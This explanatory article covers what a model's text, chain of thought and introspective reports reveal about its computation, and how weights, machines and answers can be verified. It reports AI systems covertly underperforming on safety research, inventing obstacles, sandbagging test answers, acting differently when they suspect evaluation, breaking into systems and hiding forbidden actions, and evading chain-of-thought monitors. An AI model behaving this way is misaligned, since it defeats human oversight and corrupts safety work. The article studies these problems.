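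A model's text conveys little of the computation behind it. Choosing one token from Qwen3-32B's vocabulary of 151,669 conveys at most about 17 bits, or a little over two bytes. The activations for one token take up about 4.9 megabytes, roughly two million times as much. This ratio exaggerates the loss because much of the activation data is redundant, but many different computations can still end in the same token.

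Token probabilities help a little. A model that gives "Paris" 97% and "Lyon" 1% is in a different state from one that gives them 55% and 40%, although both will usually answer "Paris". The probabilities show how close the model came to giving another answer, but not why.

### Different processes, same answers

Suppose a user tests a model on 1,000 of the 10,000 possible sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, and the model gets them all right. It may be adding, but it may also have memorized a table of answers, or add correctly except for 73 + 58, which the user didn't try. The model could give any answer from 0 to 198 to each of the 9,000 untested sums, so 199^9,000 different answer tables fit the results. Nearly all of them are absurd, and it's reasonable to bet that the model adds, but the tests alone don't rule the others out.

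Testing the model on the other 9,000 sums would show what it answers but not how it gets there, because adding the numbers and looking up the sum in a complete table give the same answer for every input. The rotated copy of Qwen3-32B is an even clearer example, because no amount of text could distinguish it from the original.

Nobody can try every prompt. If a model misbehaved only after one particular string of five tokens, a tester would have about 8 × 10^25 strings to search. Trying them all at a billion per second would take about 2.5 billion years.

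Random testing can still give an upper bound on how often a model fails. If 3,000 random prompts from real use produce no failures, the failure rate is probably below 0.1%, since a rate that high would produce at least one failure about 95% of the time. This assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

That assumption is getting harder to defend. In Apollo's tests, Astra wrote that it might be in an evaluation in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. In one test, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo doesn't consider the low rates substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra showed high awareness of being tested and the testing period was short. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions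 of one model released in November 2026, expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model.

### Why a chain of thought can be informative

The chain of thought is better evidence of the model's reasoning than the answer alone because the model uses it as input. Qwen3-32B runs its 64 layers once for each token, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence before it writes a token. If it writes down an intermediate result, the next pass can start from there. A 200-token chain of thought allows 200 × 64, or 12,800, layers of computation in sequence.

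A model might multiply 48 by 37 by writing 48 × 30 = 1,440 and 48 × 7 = 336, then adding them to get 1,776. Someone who runs the model can test whether it uses this text by changing 1,440 to 1,430 and letting it continue. If the answer becomes 1,766, the model relied on the written number. If it still answers 1,776 without commenting on the error, it probably got the product some other way.

The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo on models that often wrote that they suspected a test. Removing these remarks from the reasoning made covert misbehaviour more common, and adding them made it less common, so the remarks were affecting what the models did.

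A chain of thought can also reveal what the answer conceals. In one case from the same research, a model wrote all ten correct answers to a test question in its chain of thought, then submitted only five and changed two of them to wrong ones. Someone who saw only the submission would have concluded that the model was bad at the subject. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, and wrote that the investigation would have been much harder without the agents' chains of thought, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026).

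Still, the text can be incomplete. Reinforcement learning usually rewards the result, so a model doesn't have to write out a step that its network can compute within its layers. Claude could get from webs to eight legs by representing "spider" internally, without writing the word. A model can also write a reason that would justify its answer but didn't produce it, as the radiologist may do when a colleague presses her.

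OpenAI's system card gives an extreme example from a test of whether models can control their chains of thought. A user asked Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything else. The chain of thought described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near a window, and Astra answered correctly. Astra therefore didn't need to write about the question to answer it. The irrelevant text wasn't deceptive, because the user had asked for it.

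### When the reasoning leaves out the cause

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately reflects what led to the answer. To find out whether it omits something important, they need to know independently what influenced the answer. They usually make one change to the prompt, such as adding a hint, and compare the outputs. If the hint changes the answers and the reasoning doesn't mention it, the reasoning is incomplete.

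OpenAI ran an experiment of this kind after its researchers noticed that, on safety research tasks, Astra added unnecessary prerequisites, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. The researchers built pairs of matched coding tasks, framing one as safety research and the other as research on improving AI capabilities. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. Instructing Astra to be careful widened the gap from roughly 6 percentage points to 9.

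If the tasks were matched, the framing caused the difference. Yet in most of the sessions where the researchers first saw the problem, the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misaligned. The text often included a weaker clue, such as a brief ethical doubt.

thezvi considers the finding extremely alarming, since a model that quietly does worse on safety research could help misalignment persist in later models. Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, says they have no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He suggests that the model may treat these tasks as suspicious without wanting to refuse openly. The experiment can't decide between these explanations, but under either one, a person reading the chain of thought would usually have missed an influence on the result.

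It is also hard to call any single chain of thought unfaithful. Out of 100 checklist items, Astra would miss about 84 under the capabilities framing and 90 under the safety framing. The framing therefore accounts for only about 6 of the 90 misses, and in the other 84 or so, a chain of thought that doesn't mention the framing may be accurate.

### Less readable reasoning in 2026

OpenAI uses the word "monitorability" for how well a monitor, usually another language model, can tell from a model's text and actions what it did. In the tests for Astra, the monitor was GPT-5.6 Sol. It had to judge, for example, whether a hint had influenced an answer, which steps Astra had used to solve a maths problem, or whether Astra had cheated on a coding task. OpenAI compared its judgements with the correct ones and scored them with a measure called g-mean²:

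g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the monitor catches, and the true negative rate is the share of innocent cases that it does not flag. A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything catches every real case but clears no innocent ones, so it scores 0.

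The monitor saw the chain of thought, the actions and final outputs, or all of these together. When it saw only the chain of thought, its scores were lower for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap arose because Astra's chains of thought were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more, but it persisted in two sets of tasks because a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers while its chain of thought gave a seemingly unrelated reason.

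Scores based on actions and final outputs went up. Part of the increase was a real improvement, because Astra's final answers acknowledged a hint more often, and part came from flaws in the tests. With everything visible, Astra's scores were still lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths.

OpenAI also tested Astra with written reasoning switched off and found that it could do far more tasks this way than earlier models could. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, suggests that the length of task Astra can complete without written reasoning, measured by how long the task takes a person, may have grown about tenfold. The Stack reports that AISI's independent review also found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI has no plans to offer Astra with written reasoning switched off, but a model that can do a task without writing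 out its reasoning may also leave that reasoning out when writing is allowed.

Astra can also control its chain of thought much better than GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol can. OpenAI gave the models instructions about the style or content of their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. When the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 followed the instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. A chain of thought that a model can change on request is a less reliable record of how it reached its answer.

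OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs for a task inside ordinary, unrelated text. Tasks that require written reasoning should therefore still leave readable traces, but fewer tasks will require it if models keep getting better at working without it.

The cause of the decline in monitorability is disputed. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had partly developed Astra with a technique that makes the model more capable but conceals its reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report confused but gave no details, according to Infobae. OpenAI says in its system card that it is quite confident that architecture doesn't explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. This doesn't rule out that architecture contributed to the decline in monitorability. OpenAI is also fairly confident that it put no significant direct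 pressure on the chain of thought during training, and says that Astra's control increased along with its ability to work without written reasoning.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) cautions that its findings rest largely on tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. It also says that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. The caveat is fair for the evasion results, but the lower g-mean² scores come from tests without that instruction.

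The decline has continued in later models. According to OpenAI's summary, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. At Anthropic, Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is far better than its predecessors at working out answers without writing down its reasoning. Similar findings at two companies make it less likely that the decline is an accident of one training run.

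Results from the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest the same gap in Claude Opus 4.6 between recognizing a test and saying so in writing. The Decoder reports that recognition measured with the autoencoders exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, while written recognition stayed near zero in most.

### Asking a model about its own state

Another way to use text is to ask the model what is going on inside it. But language models learn from a lot of writing in which people describe their thoughts, so a model can produce a plausible description of an inner state whether or not the description has any connection to its activations.

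Jack Lindsey of Anthropic found a way to check such reports in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first published in 2025. He put a known concept into a model's activations and asked whether the model noticed anything. This is a form of steering. The direction for a concept c is the difference between activations on prompts about it and on neutral prompts, and the researcher adds it to the residual stream at a chosen layer:

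v_c = a_c − a_baseline

h′ = h + α v_c

The number α sets how strongly the direction is applied. If the activations are (4, 1) for "bread" and (3, 2) for neutral prompts, the direction is the difference, (1, −1). With α = 4, adding four times the direction changes a token's activations from (2, 2) to (6, −2).

The most capable models in the study, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the concept in only about 20% of trials at best. These successes are hard to explain as imitation of human writing, because nothing in the prompt revealed the concept.

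In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test on two open models, Qwen3-235B-A22B and Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, using 821 concepts. They told each model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so in half of the trials, then asked whether it detected a thought and what the thought was about. They ran 61,575 injection trials on Qwen alone, across 15 layers and 5 injection strengths.

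Qwen reported an injection in up to 53.9% of trials and named the right concept in up to 13.9%. These peaks come from different layers, 30 and 70, and both figures exclude incoherent replies. Llama reached 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but Qwen had only 30 such trials and Llama had 50. A model with a false-alarm rate of almost 10% could still raise no false alarms in 30 trials.

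When Qwen named the wrong concept, it seems to have detected that something was unusual and then filled in a common, concrete word. It said "apple" in 3,542 of its 4,733 wrong guesses, or 74.8%. If Qwen could partly read the injected concept, its wrong guesses should be related to that concept, such as "cake" for "bread".

A simple detector could behave this way if it measured only how far the activations are from their expected values. In the example above, "bread" moves the token's list by (4, −4), a distance of about 5.7. If the direction for "ocean" were (−1, 1), it would move the list by (−4, 4), which is the same distance. The detector would raise an alarm both times and have no information about which concept caused it.

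The model could still name the concept correctly some of the time, because the injection makes it more likely to write about bread whatever the question is. Lindsey makes a similar point, and considers detecting the injection more interesting than naming the concept. He suggests that models detect it through a mechanism that responds to anomalies, but they detect some concepts more often than others, so the mechanism may respond only to certain directions.

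Other experiments by Lederman and Mahowald also separate detecting an injected concept from naming it. In one, they made the concept visible by starting the model's side of the conversation with a word such as "Bread" instead of "Ok". This raised Qwen's naming rate by up to 17.7 percentage points but its detection rate by at most 11.4. In another, they stopped the injection before the model began to answer, and it named the concept correctly far less often. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) likewise finds that separate circuits in different layers handle detection and naming.

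Some evidence counts against this interpretation. *Latent Introspection* (2026) injected a concept during the first part of a conversation and stopped the injection before asking about it, so the visible text was the same with or without an injection. The models' answers still carried some information about which concept had been injected. However, the paper doesn't establish whether noticing an injection and naming the concept use the same mechanism, and it leaves open the possibility that a general anomaly signal combined with lingering traces of the concept explains both.

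Qwen's "yes" is also less reliable than the absence of false alarms suggests. At many layers, an injection made Qwen as likely to say that another model had received one as to say that it had received one itself. Even at layer 30, where Qwen clearly reported injections into itself more often, in 29% of trials the strongest injection led it to say that it felt as though it had hands. In 16.3% of coherent trials, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald still find a real effect at such layers, because Qwen said yes more often when asked about an injection into itself.

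A "no" answer is also weak evidence that nothing was injected. At Qwen's best layer, 100 trials with 50 injections would produce about 27 correct reports and 23 misses, so even with no false alarms, about 23 of the 73 "no" answers, nearly a third, would be wrong. The activations contained more information than the answers. In trials where the models said no, the logit lens often showed the odds of "yes" in the middle layers at 10 to 1,000 times their normal level, before later layers suppressed them.

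These experiments don't directly test whether a model can report an intention to deceive. An injected concept is an artificial disturbance, and models might be better or worse at reporting states that arise naturally. But if a model often can't identify a concept that a researcher has just added, its statement that it has no hidden goal is weak evidence by itself.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

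On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that its priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. It had mainly been pursuing a long-term effort to fully understand neural networks by breaking them down into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now gives more weight to work that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes monitoring models for misalignment that isn't stated in their text, finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, and doing basic research on model cognition at several levels of abstraction.

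Lindsey's announcement cites a decline in monitorability in both Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. As models do more of their thinking without writing it down, people who read only their outputs and chains of thought may catch fewer problems. This is one reason the team considers it more urgent to improve and deploy white-box monitors, which inspect the activations directly.

Another reason to look beyond a model's text is the growing number of incidents to investigate. Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and computer systems, and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and which parts of its situation led to the decision. They may not be able to answer either question from text alone. Anthropic also wants to predict how its training will affect the alignment of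 future models.

The announcement isn't evidence that full decomposition is impossible, because the stated reasons are mostly about what safety work needs now. Cammarata's argument that a whole network may be easier to understand than selected parts is a reason to think it may be possible. But a monitor can be useful long before anyone has a complete explanation, if it catches problems that don't show up in the text.

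A customer who sees only the model's text still has to trust the company's account of what its white-box monitors found.

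## What can be verified at each level

How much a customer has to take on trust depends on what the company claims. Suppose a hospital sends questions to a provider that says it runs Qwen3-32B. The hospital, or an auditor it hires, might want to check any of these claims:

1. This file holds the approved weights.
2. This machine ran those weights.
3. This answer came from those weights.
4. The network has a stated property for every input in a range.
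5. The model behaves well on a set of tests.
6. The model reasons in a certain way, or has no hidden aim.

The list roughly follows the levels of description, from stored bytes up to reasoning. Checking the file takes about a minute, but nobody yet knows how to determine whether a model has a hidden goal.

### Checking the file

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint. If the fingerprint of the provider's file matches that of the file Qwen published, the auditor can treat the two files as identical.

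Hashing the 65.5 gigabytes of Qwen3-32B takes just over a minute at one gigabyte per second. An auditor can also check part of a file with a Merkle tree, which is built by hashing small pieces of the file and then hashing the hashes in pairs until one remains. Qwen3-32B divides into about 64 million pieces of 1,024 bytes, and checking one piece against the final hash requires 26 other hashes, or 832 bytes.

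Matching hashes show only that two files are the same. The approved file passes even if the person who approved it did not know what the model does, and the rotated copy of Qwen3-32B fails even though it gives the same answers. The reference hash also has to come from a trustworthy source. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a system for proving a model's outputs, requires that the server never supply it. Anyone can compute the hash of an open model, but outsiders can't do this for a proprietary model because they don't have the file.

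### Checking the machine

The file on the disk may not be the one the server loads. Hardware attestation addresses this with a chip that can sign statements about its own software:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip and vouches for the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads.
3. The auditor sends a random number, so that the provider can't replay an old reply.
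4. The chip signs the hash and the random number with its secret key, and the auditor checks the signature.

If the software also hashes the weights as it loads them, the signed reply can include that hash. Signing takes a fraction of a second, so most of the cost is in buying and setting up suitable hardware. But the auditor has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted a key from a chip. The provider keeps the chip in its own building, so it has plenty of time to try to extract one.

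Signature methods can also become unsafe. According to thezvi, in late 2026 the US government and companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand attacks by quantum computers. Attestation keys that use older methods would need replacing too.

An auditor with a copy of the weights could repeat the computation instead of trusting the chip. This can be faster than producing the original answer, because the auditor already has the whole text and can process its tokens in parallel. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that it is often three to five times faster.

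### Why a second run may not match

Computers store weights and activations with a limited number of digits, so they have to round. Near 100 million, the usual 32-bit format can hold only multiples of 8. The sum (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1, but 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) gives 0, because the computer rounds −99,999,999 to −100,000,000 before the last addition.

A GPU adds up thousands of products to compute one number in a layer, and the order of addition depends on the chip, the software and how many questions it is processing at once. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes how this order affects a model's attention scores and final scores. The differences are tiny, but they can affect which token the model picks when two are almost tied. If "Paris" scores 3.5001 and "The" scores 3.5000, an error of 0.0002 can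 swap them, and the model then continues from a different first word.

Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen3 model received the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, even though the software always chose the highest-scoring token and added no deliberate randomness. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues that compared 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. The outputs of reasoning models diverged within about 100 tokens on essentially every problem, and accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9%.

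An honest provider could therefore fail an exact comparison. One remedy is to make the GPU add numbers in the same order regardless of what else it is processing. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, published kernels that do this but slow matrix multiplication by about 20%. According to *LLM-42* (2026), the popular serving programs vLLM and SGLang have adopted the approach. *LLM-42* proposes a looser version, which generates tokens the fast way, checks them with a repeatable computation and goes back if the results differ. Neither method guarantees the same result on a different GPU architecture.

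### Checking despite the rounding

An auditor can also accept small differences and measure whether they are small enough. Karvonen and colleagues do this with a method called Token-DiFR, which relies on how many serving programs choose tokens. The program adds a random number to each token's score and picks the highest total. If the provider and the auditor start their random number generators from the same seed, they get the same random numbers. The auditor then computes

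δ = (ℓ[a] + T·g[a]) − (ℓ[p] + T·g[p])

where a is the token the auditor gets, p is the token the provider claims, ℓ is a token's score, g is its random number and T is the temperature. Suppose the auditor's totals are 5.15 for "Paris", 5.12 for "The" and 2.00 for "Lyon". If the provider claims "The", δ is 0.03, which rounding could explain. If it claims "Lyon", δ is 3.15, which rounding almost certainly can't. The auditor averages δ over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs.

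More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in the tests. With 300 tokens of output, the method almost perfectly separated honest providers from ones that had compressed the weights to 4 bits. Detection was harder when the honest runs came from two types of GPU. For one Qwen3 model, the variation between GPUs made a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 hard to detect.

Faults of this kind happen. Karvonen and colleagues mention vendors of the open model Kimi K2 whose tool use was only 61–72% similar to a reference version. They also describe a bug at Anthropic that put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts and went undetected for weeks. Spot checks are much better at finding persistent faults like these than rare ones. If a provider secretly swapped the model for one answer in 1,000, an auditor who checked 100 random answers would have less than a 10% chance of checking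 any swapped answer.

The provider can also send a fingerprint of the activations along with the text. *TOPLOC* uses 258 bytes per 32 tokens and reports perfect accuracy in its own tests, although Karvonen and colleagues say its threshold fails to catch minor changes such as compressed weights. Their own fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, detected 4-bit weights from two tokens.

A more basic weakness is that a fingerprint shows how the model processes a text but not whether the model wrote it. A dishonest provider could write an answer by hand, run it through the approved model and send the resulting activations, and the fingerprint would match perfectly. Token-DiFR is harder to fool in this way because it also checks the choice of each token.

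### Proving where an answer came from

All of these checks require the auditor to have the weights and run the model. There are ways to check a computation with much less work. Suppose a server computes the sums for neurons A and B in the small network. For the token (3, 1), it should return 2.5 and −1. The hospital has picked two secret numbers in advance, say 2 and 3, and used them to combine the neurons' incoming weights:

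2 × (0.5, 1) + 3 × (−1, 2) = (−2, 8)

It now does two short calculations:

- combined weights and input: −2 × 3 + 8 × 1 = 2
- secret numbers and the server's answer: 2 × 2.5 + 3 × (−1) = 2

The results agree. If the server had returned 2.5 and 0, the second result would have been 5. Without the secret numbers, a server can't reliably produce a wrong answer that passes. For a matrix of 5,120 by 25,600, as in Qwen3-32B, the check takes 30,720 multiplications instead of 131 million.

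*Maverick* (2026) describes a system in which a server multiplies the matrices and the client checks the results using stored projections of the weights. For a version of Meta's Llama 4 with about 400 gigabytes of weights, the client stores only 3.3 gigabytes, and the server does no work beyond running the model.

The small example convinces only the hospital, because nobody else knows whether the hospital chose its secret numbers honestly. A cryptographic proof of inference is a file that anyone can check without having the weights. It shows that a particular output follows from a particular input and from weights with a published hash. If the proof reveals nothing else about the weights, it is a zero-knowledge proof.

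Solberg's system, Sable, replaces the model's rounded arithmetic with whole numbers and fixes every rounding step in advance, so there is exactly one correct output. The proof uses arithmetic modulo 2,130,706,433, keeping only the remainder after dividing by that number. If the divisor were 7, for example, 9 and 2 would count as the same number, so a cheating server could claim that 5 + 4 = 2. Sable therefore has to show that no number in the computation gets large enough to wrap around. The longest sum in Qwen3-32B's feed-forward step adds 25,600 products of at most 127 × 127 each, so its total is at most about 413 million, safely below the limit.

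Proofs of this kind have become much faster. The table shows recent results, which come from different hardware and prove different amounts of text.

| System | What it proved | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to check | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One run of Llama-2-7B | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
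| Sable | 4,096 tokens of Qwen3-32B | 122 s | Up to 477 MiB | Up to 56 s | Solberg |
| FlashProve | One token after a 1,024-token prompt, on a 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 | 59 s | About 19 MB | About 21 s | *Maverick*; size from Solberg |

zkLLM dates from 2024, and FlashProve is a zero-knowledge system that Anthropic released in 2026. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which measured zkLLM, also proposes a far cheaper check. The server commits to all its activations with a Merkle tree, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals the values along a path through the network. Checking them takes about 12 milliseconds. The drawback is that a sample can miss a small change. If a server falsified one neuron out of the 25,600 in a layer, a check of one random neuron would find it once in 25,600 attempts.

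Full proofs are still slow and expensive. For the older Qwen2.5-32B, Sable took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and a 4,096-token request cost 6.4 cents. Sable also isn't zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a few of the encoded weights, and about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct them all, so Solberg recommends it only for open models.

Sable's proofs apply only if the provider serves its whole-number version of Qwen3-32B, which behaves differently from the ordinary version. The two versions pick the same most likely token at only 82.4% of positions, and the whole-number version scored 1.4 and 1.7 points lower on two standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic. Results from earlier tests of the ordinary version may therefore not apply exactly to the whole-number version.

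The person checking must also see the full input. Providers often add hidden instructions before the user's message, and a proof about the combined text doesn't show what the model would produce from the message alone. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, according to Solberg, and it accepts an answer that the server has cut short as a valid shorter answer. The software could also contain bugs, because Anthropic used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify FlashProve's protocol but only tested the code that carries it out.

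None of these checks shows that the answer is true. If Qwen3-32B answers "Lyon" to the question about France, a valid proof shows only that Qwen3-32B produced that wrong answer.

### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a network has a stated property for every input in a range. The small network can show how it works. Call the token's two numbers x and y. The score for "Paris" is

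score = x + 0.5y + 0.25B

where B is neuron B's activation, which equals −x + 2y if that is positive and 0 otherwise. (Neuron A's effects on this score cancel out.) Suppose someone claims that the score never exceeds 4.5 when x is between 1 and 3 and y is between 1 and 2. Testing can't prove this, because there are infinitely many inputs in the range.

A quick method is to find the largest possible value of each part. The first part, x + 0.5y, is at most 4, and B is at most 3, so the score is at most 4 + 0.75 = 4.75. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because it combines x = 3 in one part with x = 1 in the other, which can't happen on the same input.

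Splitting the problem into two cases gives a tighter answer:

- If B is off, x is at least 2y, so y is at most 1.5. The score is x + 0.5y, which is at most 3.75.
- If B is on, the score simplifies to 0.75x + y, which is at most 4.25.

The score is therefore at most 4.25 for every input in the range, and the claim is true.

One neuron needed two cases, but ten can need 2^10, or 1,024, and in the worst case each added neuron doubles the number again. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that the general verification problem is NP-complete for networks whose neurons turn negative sums into zero. Computer scientists believe no method can solve every problem of this type efficiently. Katz and colleagues also verified properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each.

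Newer tools skip many of the splits by showing that a neuron is always on or always off in the chosen range. They can verify much larger networks, mostly image classifiers and usually for small changes to one picture. For Qwen3-32B, splitting on every neuron for a single token would give 2^1,638,400 cases, a number with nearly half a million digits. This is only a rough comparison because Qwen3's smooth rule doesn't divide neurons cleanly into on and off, but numbers this large are why nobody verifies models of this size by splitting into cases.

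It is also difficult to say what should be proved about a language model. A program could try to prove that "Paris" gets a higher score than "Lyon" for some set of inputs, because that property is exact. To prove that the model doesn't deceive users, someone would first have to translate that claim into a formula about numbers, and the proof would support the claim only to the extent that the translation was accurate.

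### From test results to hidden aims

Good results on a set of tests are much easier to obtain. They don't show how the model would behave on other inputs, or whether it behaved well because it recognized the tests.

The lower-level checks can make test results more useful. Suppose an auditor tests a model and records the hash of its weights, and a customer later receives an answer with a proof that refers to the same hash. The customer then knows the answer came from the model the auditor tested. Without this proof, a company could submit one model for testing and serve another, or change the model after the tests.

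Every check on the file, the machine and the answer can succeed while the model's aims remain unknown. Anthropic trained a version of Claude to exploit biases in reward models and hide this. Suppose Anthropic had published the hash of that model's weights, run it on a perfectly attested machine and attached a proof of inference to every answer. If a user asked "What is 17 times 23?", the hash would match, the signature would be valid, and the proof would confirm that the answer, 391, came from those weights. None of these checks would reveal the hidden objective, because it is part of the approved weights.

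Evidence about a model's aims has to come from interpreting its activations and testing that interpretation with interventions. This method can support a specific claim about one part of the computation, but the claim that a model has no hidden aim covers the whole network.

### Why it is harder to show that nothing is there

An investigator needs only one convincing example to show that a model contains a harmful behaviour. If a certain phrase makes a coding model insert a security hole, anyone with access can type the phrase and see it happen. But the investigator would have to rule out every phrase and every mechanism, including ones nobody has thought of, to show that a model has no harmful behaviour.

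If an audit finds no hidden aim in a model, that is evidence that the model has none, but the strength of the evidence depends on how often the audit detects hidden aims. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models have a hidden aim, and an audit detects 15% of them without false alarms. That is about the best rate that AI auditors achieved using natural language autoencoders without access to the training data. The audit would find 15 of the 100 and pass the other 985 models, of which 85 would have a hidden aim. Passing the audit would lower the probability of a hidden aim only from 10% to about 8.6%. Passing an audit that detected 90% would lower it to about 1.1%.

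These rates also come from aims that researchers planted themselves. An aim that arose by accident in training, or that someone had disguised, might be harder to find. Theoretical work in cryptography shows that, under standard assumptions, someone who trains a network can plant some behaviours that nobody could feasibly detect. This rules out a general guarantee that careful inspection will find every behaviour, though it doesn't mean that ordinary training produces undetectable ones.

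### What outsiders may inspect

Most outside evaluators used to work mainly by sending prompts to a model and reading its answers. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argued that auditors need more than this. With white-box access, they can search for harmful inputs more efficiently, examine the model's internal states and retrain it to see which abilities come back. The paper also called for access to information outside the model, such as its training data, documentation and the company's own test results. The audits of the Claude version with the hidden objective show how much access to training text can help.

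In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work inside the company. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic said the evaluators could observe training, talk to staff and examine how it builds and deploys its models. It named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for this work and already had a business partnership with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

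On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given employee-level access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal tools and systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

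Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of a risk report, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish.

This is much more than black-box access, and METR can now compare what Anthropic says about its risks with internal evidence. But the ban on architecture details limits low-level checks. An evaluator who doesn't know how the matrices fit together can't write an independent program to re-run the model, and would have to rely on Anthropic's tools. Anthropic also chooses who evaluates it. Customers still have to trust someone, although METR has less reason than Anthropic to present the model favourably.

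In the European Union, some of this access no longer depends on a company's consent. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to request technical documentation from the makers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The makers' obligations had applied since 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026).

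The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set covered safety, security and independent evaluations, and that another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data. The threat of a fine for false or misleading information makes honesty more likely, but a written reply is the company's own account, and the AI Office would need other evidence to verify it.

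If the replies aren't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Source code alone would reveal little about how a model reasons. The wording seems broad enough to include weights and activations, but a company might dispute that, and evaluators who got them would still have to interpret them.
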